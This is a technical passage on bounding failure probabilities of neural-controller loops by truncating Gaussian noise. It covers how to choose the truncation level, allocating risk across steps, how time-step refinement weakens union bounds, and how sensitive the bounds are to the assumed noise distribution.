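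For an unlimited horizon, Zhi and colleagues set c = 0 and v = 1 in the certificate conditions, which bounds the failure probability by V(x_0). No such certificate can give a bound below 1 for the example loop, because the loop eventually fails with probability 1. When the guaranteed safety probability over an unlimited horizon is too low, they use finite horizons instead, with bounds that change linearly or exponentially over time.

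They tested their tool, UniQQ, on four standard control problems with neural controllers. Adding simulation results to the training objective tightened the bounds by up to 47.5%. Requiring the conditions to hold only over several steps taken together reduced the computation needed for verification by 25% on average.

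## Choosing where to cut

Any choice of κ is sound, because the accounting inequality adds the probability of the excluded noise to the bound on the failure probability. A small κ makes the check easier to pass, but the excluded probability may be so large that the bound is of little use. Increasing κ can make that probability negligible, but it also enlarges the reachable sets. If they then overlap the unsafe set, the check fails and gives no bound.

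### Searching for the largest κ that passes

If the only goal is to meet a fixed risk budget δ, the analyst needs to run the verifier only once, with the smallest κ for which N · p(κ) ≤ δ. For δ = 0.01 and N = 50, this is κ = 3.72, and the example loop fails the check. The analyst can then search smaller values of κ for a weaker guarantee that the verifier can prove.

With exact propagation, the search is simple. The truncation set for a smaller κ lies inside the set for a larger one, so its reachable sets do too, and a loop that passes at one κ passes at every smaller one. The analyst can therefore bisect:

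1. Start the lower end at the κ where N · p(κ) = 1, since passing below that value proves nothing. For N = 50 this is 2.33.
2. Start the upper end at a value that fails, such as 8.
3. Run the verifier at the midpoint. If the loop passes, the midpoint becomes the lower end. Otherwise it becomes the upper end.
4. Repeat until the ends are close together, and report the largest κ that passed.

Ten runs narrow the range for κ from 2.33–8 to a width of less than 0.01. An error of 0.01 in κ changes the bound by about 3% near κ = 3 and 5% near κ = 5, so more precision is rarely worth the computing time.

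In the example loop, the reachable set approaches ±2κσ, so the largest κ that passes is the safe limit divided by 2σ. The table shows how the result changes if the safe limit moves outwards:

| Safe limit | Largest κ | Union bound over 50 steps | True failure probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 3 | 0.135 | 9.8 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 0.8 | 4 | 3.2 × 10⁻³ | 2.0 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 1.0 | 5 | 2.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶ |

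A loop with more room gets a much smaller bound, but the bound is also more conservative. It is about 14,000 times the true probability at a limit of 0.6 and about 10¹¹ times at a limit of 1.0.

### When a wider cut passes and a narrower one fails

Relaxations of the network can break the order that bisection relies on. Consider a different loop with the same noise, which starts at 0, runs for two steps and is unsafe above 0.6:

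x_{t+1} = x_t + u_t + w_t, with u_t = −ReLU(ReLU(x_t + 0.05) − 0.2).

The controller does nothing below 0.15 and returns any higher state to 0.15. For κ above 1.5, the exact upper limit on the state after two steps is therefore 0.15 + κσ, and the loop is safe up to κ = 4.5.

Suppose the verifier computes each neuron's input range with plain intervals and then applies CROWN's slope rule. After the first step, the input of the outer neuron ranges from −0.2 to κσ − 0.15. For κ below 3.5, this range extends further below zero than above it, so the lower line has slope 0. The bound then leaves out the controller's correction, and the computed upper limit is 2κσ. Once κ reaches 3.5, the slope is 1, the bound includes the correction, and the computed limit drops to 0.15 + κσ. The loop passes up to κ = 3, fails between 3 and 3.5, and passes again up to 4.5.

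If a bisection tests 3.2, where verification fails, it discards all larger values and settles at 3. For two steps, this bounds the excluded probability by 0.0054, instead of the 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ obtained at 4.5. The pass at 4.5 is still a valid proof, because it covers all the noise within ±3.2σ.

The analyst can guard against this by first testing a coarse grid of values and keeping the largest that passes. Alternatively, the analyst can fix the slopes of the lower lines while κ varies. The bounds then only loosen as κ grows, but they may be looser than necessary at any given κ. Time limits cause a similar problem in branch-and-bound tools, because a run that stops early counts as a failure whatever its κ.

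Janson, Schmerling and Pavone (2015), in *Monte Carlo Motion Planning for Robot Trajectory Optimization Under Uncertainty*, ran into a similar problem in path planning. Their program enlarges every obstacle by the same margin, plans a path, estimates its collision probability by simulation, and bisects on the margin until the estimate matches a target. In one test, a slightly larger margin closed off a route with a collision probability of 1.5%, and the planner switched to a route with 0.3%. The 1% target fell between the two, so the search could get stuck there. To fix this, they block the riskier route with an extra obstacle and let the search try smaller margins again.

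### What a smaller risk budget costs

For one Gaussian noise value per step, p(κ) is at most e^{−κ²/2}. The budget δ is therefore always met by

κ = √(2 log(N/δ)).

The exact κ is somewhat smaller. For N = 50:

| Risk budget δ | Exact κ | κ from the formula | Safe limit the example loop would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 3.72 | 4.13 | 0.74 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 5.20 | 5.55 | 1.04 |
| 10⁻⁸ | 6.36 | 6.68 | 1.27 |

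The first thousandfold reduction in δ widens the truncation set by 40%, and the second widens it by another 22%. The width depends on N and δ only through the ratio N/δ, so making the horizon a thousand times as long widens the set by the same amount as reducing δ a thousandfold.

Janson and colleagues make a similar point about clearance from obstacles. A Gaussian's 0.01th percentile is only about 20% further from the mean than its 0.1th percentile. A planner that greatly overestimates the collision probability may therefore find a path only slightly longer, unless the extra clearance closes off a route.

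If the analyst also measures the unsafe noise inside the truncation set, they can search for the κ that minimises the sum of the inner unsafe mass and the tail mass. If the inner mass is exact, a wider cut always lowers this sum. With CROWN's bounds at slope 1, the sum for the example loop has a minimum of 0.04 near κ = 3.6 and is about 0.077 at κ = 3.2 and 0.06 at κ = 4, so a few trial values are enough to get close to the minimum.

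### Different cuts at different steps

So far κ has been the same at every step, but the union bound also allows a different κ for each noise value. How much this helps depends on when the loop has to be safe.

Suppose that the example loop only has to be safe at step N. The final state is

x_N = w_{N−1} + 0.5w_{N−2} + 0.25w_{N−3} + …,

so noise that arrives j steps before the last noise value has weight 2^{−j}. Let κ_j be its truncation level. The final state stays within 0.6 if

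κ_0 + κ_1/2 + κ_2/4 + … ≤ 6,

and the analyst wants to minimise the total tail mass p(κ_0) + p(κ_1) + p(κ_2) + … under this condition.

Widening the interval for κ_j slightly lowers its tail mass in proportion to the normal density φ(κ_j), and uses up room in proportion to 2^{−j}. At the best allocation, the ratio of the two is the same for every j, since otherwise the analyst could lower the total by moving room from one interval to another. Hence φ(κ_j) = 2^{−j}φ(κ_0), and taking logarithms gives

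κ_j² = κ_0² + 2j ln 2.

Using all the available room gives limits of κ_0 = 2.78 for the latest noise and 3.02, 3.24 and 3.44 for the noise one, two and three steps earlier. The limit for noise ten steps earlier is 4.64, but it takes up almost no room because the loop has halved that noise ten times. The tail masses add up to 0.0104, compared with 0.135 for equal cuts. This bound hardly depends on the horizon, rising from 0.0102 for ten steps to 0.0104 for 5,000.

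The gain nearly disappears when every step must be safe. The schedule gives early noise wide limits, which enlarges the earlier reachable sets. At step 49, for example, the set extends to 0.645. Applying the schedule separately to each of the 50 steps doesn't help either. Each noise value is the most recent one at some step, so it must stay within 2.78σ, and the bound rises to 0.28.

When safety is required at every step, the best schedule limits the first four noise values to 3.66, 3.47, 3.26 and 3.04 standard deviations and all later ones to 3. The early limits can be wider because the reachable sets have not yet grown to their full size. This schedule lowers the bound by about 5%, from 0.135 to 0.128.

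### Risk allocation in control

Unequal budgets are more useful when the loop has more room at some steps than at others. Ono and Williams (2008), in *Efficient Motion Planning Algorithm for Stochastic Dynamic Systems*, illustrate this with a racing car whose total probability of hitting a wall must stay below 0.1%. A good driver leaves a narrow margin at the corner, where it saves time, and a wide one on the straight, where it adds little time. They call this division of the total risk among the steps a risk allocation.

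Their algorithm starts with equal shares and repeats the following steps:

1. Turn each share into a safety margin and plan the best path that respects the margins.
2. Find the steps where the path does not touch the margin. Their actual risk is below their share, so reduce the share part of the way towards the actual risk.
3. Divide the freed risk equally among the steps where the path does touch the margin.

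No round can make the plan worse, but the algorithm may still miss the best allocation. Finding the best allocation is nevertheless a convex problem for linear systems with Gaussian noise and a convex cost when the total risk is at most 0.5, as Ono and Williams prove in *Iterative Risk Allocation*.

*Covariance Steering with Optimal Risk Allocation* (2020) compares equal shares with the iterative method for an allowed failure probability of 0.03. Equal shares kept the true probability far below the limit, leaving much of the allowed risk unused, while the iterative method came very close to the limit. *Stochastic Data-Driven Predictive Control with Equivalence to Stochastic MPC* (2023) extends the iterative method to problems with a separate probability limit at each time step.

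These methods allocate risk to states, whereas truncation allocates it to noise values. A wide interval for one noise value enlarges the reachable sets at several later steps, so the analyst cannot adjust the steps independently. Risk allocation is better suited to the deviation bound, which already has a separate risk for each step.

Suppose only five of the 50 steps pass close to an obstacle, the state is Gaussian, and the total budget is 0.01. Equal shares require a margin of 3.72 standard deviations at every step. Giving the five critical steps 95% of the budget reduces their margin by about a sixth, to 3.11, and raises the margin at the other steps to 4.39. The overall guarantee stays the same.

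### Combining several truncation sets

Gleason and colleagues use several noise sets to enlarge the set of initial states they can certify. For a single initial state, several sets can also lower the bound on the failure probability, because if the loop passes with each set, a run can fail only if its noise sequence lies outside all of them.

In the example loop, the first set allows noise up to ±3σ at every step. Another 50 sets, one for each step, allow noise up to ±4σ at that step, limit the three values before it to ±1.85σ, and keep the rest within ±3σ. The loop passes all 51 checks. With independent noise, a run contains a value beyond 3σ with probability 0.126, but about three quarters of these runs lie in one of the additional sets. The failure probability is therefore at most 0.031, about a quarter of the bound from the first set alone. This bound requires 51 verifier runs instead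 of one.

Noise sets can also show that a required safety probability α cannot be met. Gleason and colleagues choose a set that contains the noise value at each step with probability (1 − α)^{1/N}, which is 0.725 for α = 0.8 and five steps. If the system leaves its safe region even with the most favourable noise in this set, its probability of staying safe is at most α. Using several such sets rules out more initial states. The test is inconclusive for the example loop, which always stays safe when the noise is zero. In a tighter problem, it can spare the analyst a search for a κ that does not exist.

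### Using several probability levels at once

A controller can also consider several probability levels when it chooses commands. In *Safe and Performant Control via Efficient Overapproximation of the Reachable Set*, Cao and Coogan (2025) compute reachable sets for a disturbance at the 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% probability levels. The controller minimises a weighted sum over the four sets that rewards overlap with the goal and penalises overlap with an obstacle.

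They tested this on a model of a vehicle with an unknown friction coefficient between 0.1 and 0.6. For each strategy, they computed one sequence of commands and simulated it 1,000 times:

| Levels used | Runs that reached the goal | Runs that hit the obstacle | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% only | 580 | 0 | 162 seconds |
| 25% only | 719 | 256 | 154 seconds |
| All four | 651 | 0 | 527 seconds |

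Planning with all four levels reached the goal more often than planning only for the worst case, with no observed collisions. The penalty discourages overlap with the obstacle but does not forbid it, so the method itself does not bound the collision probability. With zero collisions in 1,000 runs, the 95% upper confidence bound on that probability is 0.3%. The friction coefficient is drawn once per run. If new noise were drawn at every step, the excluded probability at each level would have to cover all the steps.

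Analysing a loop with truncated noise at several values of κ bounds the probability that the state strays beyond each of several limits. For the example loop, the table of safe limits gives these bounds for ±0.6, ±0.8 and ±1.0. Having several bounds is useful when a small violation is a nuisance and a large one is dangerous.

### Why finer time steps make the bound worse

With a union bound, refining the time grid eventually makes the result less accurate. Janson and colleagues prove this for a robot with Gaussian noise on a fixed path. Every point on the path has a collision probability of at least some ε > 0, so the sum over k points is at least kε and grows without limit. The product formula tends to 1 instead. In one planar example, the sum gave a collision probability of 22.67%, while simulation gave 1.01%.

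Frey, Steiner and How (2020), in *Collision Probabilities for Continuous-Time Systems Without Sampling*, point out that a coarse grid has the opposite fault of missing collisions between grid points. The example loop shows both errors if its steps are samples of a continuous process with the same distribution at those times. A standard approximation for rare crossings gives a probability of about 2 × 10⁻⁴ that this process leaves ±0.6 at any moment during the 50 time units. Summing the exact probabilities at whole steps gives 10⁻⁵, 20 times too low. With 100 grid points per time unit, the sum is 10⁻³, five times too high.

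Conditioning each step on safety at the previous step reduces the double counting. In the planar example of Janson and colleagues, an approximation of this kind gave 2.04%. It is not a guaranteed upper bound, however. For a three-dimensional system it averaged 0.59%, compared with 0.66% in simulation. Frey and colleagues instead estimate the probability that the system first enters a collision during each interval. A run can have only one first entry, so summing the exact probabilities of these events counts no run twice. Their approximation improves as the grid gets finer.

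*Fast-reactive probabilistic motion planning for high-dimensional robots* (2020) keeps the sum over grid points and makes it less conservative by reallocating risk to where it is most useful, but this does not remove the double counting.

Truncation suffers more than a sum of exact state probabilities. Halving the time step doubles the number of noise values but reduces the standard deviation of each by only about √2. The worst-case total therefore grows by about √2, and the largest κ that passes falls. For the continuous version of the example loop:

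| Length of time step | Noise values | Largest κ | Union bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 3 | 0.135 |
| 1/2 | 100 | 2.15 | 3.1 |
| 1/4 | 200 | 1.53 | 25 |

Halving the time step once makes the bound useless, so an analyst should keep the step at which the noise enters the loop. If the noise is continuous, the probabilistic tube from the deviation method is a better choice because its bound covers every moment without summing over steps.

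### How far to trust the Gaussian tail

A large κ makes the bound small but also makes it depend on noise that nobody has observed. At κ = 3, one noise value in 370 falls outside the truncation set, and a few thousand measurements can test that rate. At κ = 5, the rate is one in 1.7 million. Confirming this rate at 95% confidence would take about 5.2 million measurements, or six days of data at ten per second, even if every measurement fell inside the set.

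A small error in σ has a larger effect at large κ. Suppose the true standard deviation in the example loop is 0.11 instead of 0.10. The verifier's proof still holds for the same interval, but ±0.3 is now only 2.73 standard deviations, and ±0.5 only 4.55:

| Assumed κ | Bound with σ = 0.10 | Bound with σ = 0.11 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.135 | 0.32 | 2.4 times |
| 5 | 2.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.7 × 10⁻⁴ | 9.6 times |

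An error of this size is easy to make. With 200 independent Gaussian measurements, the 95% margin of error for σ is about 10%. Reducing it to 1% takes about 19,000 measurements, and even a 1% error changes the bound at κ = 5 by nearly 30%. The analyst can protect against this error by using the upper end of the confidence interval for σ, which widens the truncation set by about the margin of error.

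An error in the shape of the distribution is harder to correct. Suppose one noise value in 1,000 comes from a gust with three times the usual standard deviation. This raises the overall standard deviation by only 0.4%. At κ = 3, the bound rises from 0.135 to 0.151. At κ = 5, it rises from 2.9 × 10⁻⁵ to 0.0048, about 170 times its original value. A sample of 1,000 measurements would contain a value beyond 5σ only about one time in ten, so the analyst would probably not notice the error. For the rescaled Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, the bound at κ = 5 would be 0.16.

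The analyst can also bound the tail mass directly from data, without assuming a distribution. If 10,000 independent measurements from the same operating conditions all lie within ±0.5, the probability of a value outside that range is at most 3 × 10⁻⁴ with 95% confidence. If the loop passes verification with noise truncated at ±0.5, its failure probability over 50 steps is then at most 0.015. The Gaussian figure is 2.9 × 10⁻⁵, about 500 times smaller, because it assumes the shape of the tail.
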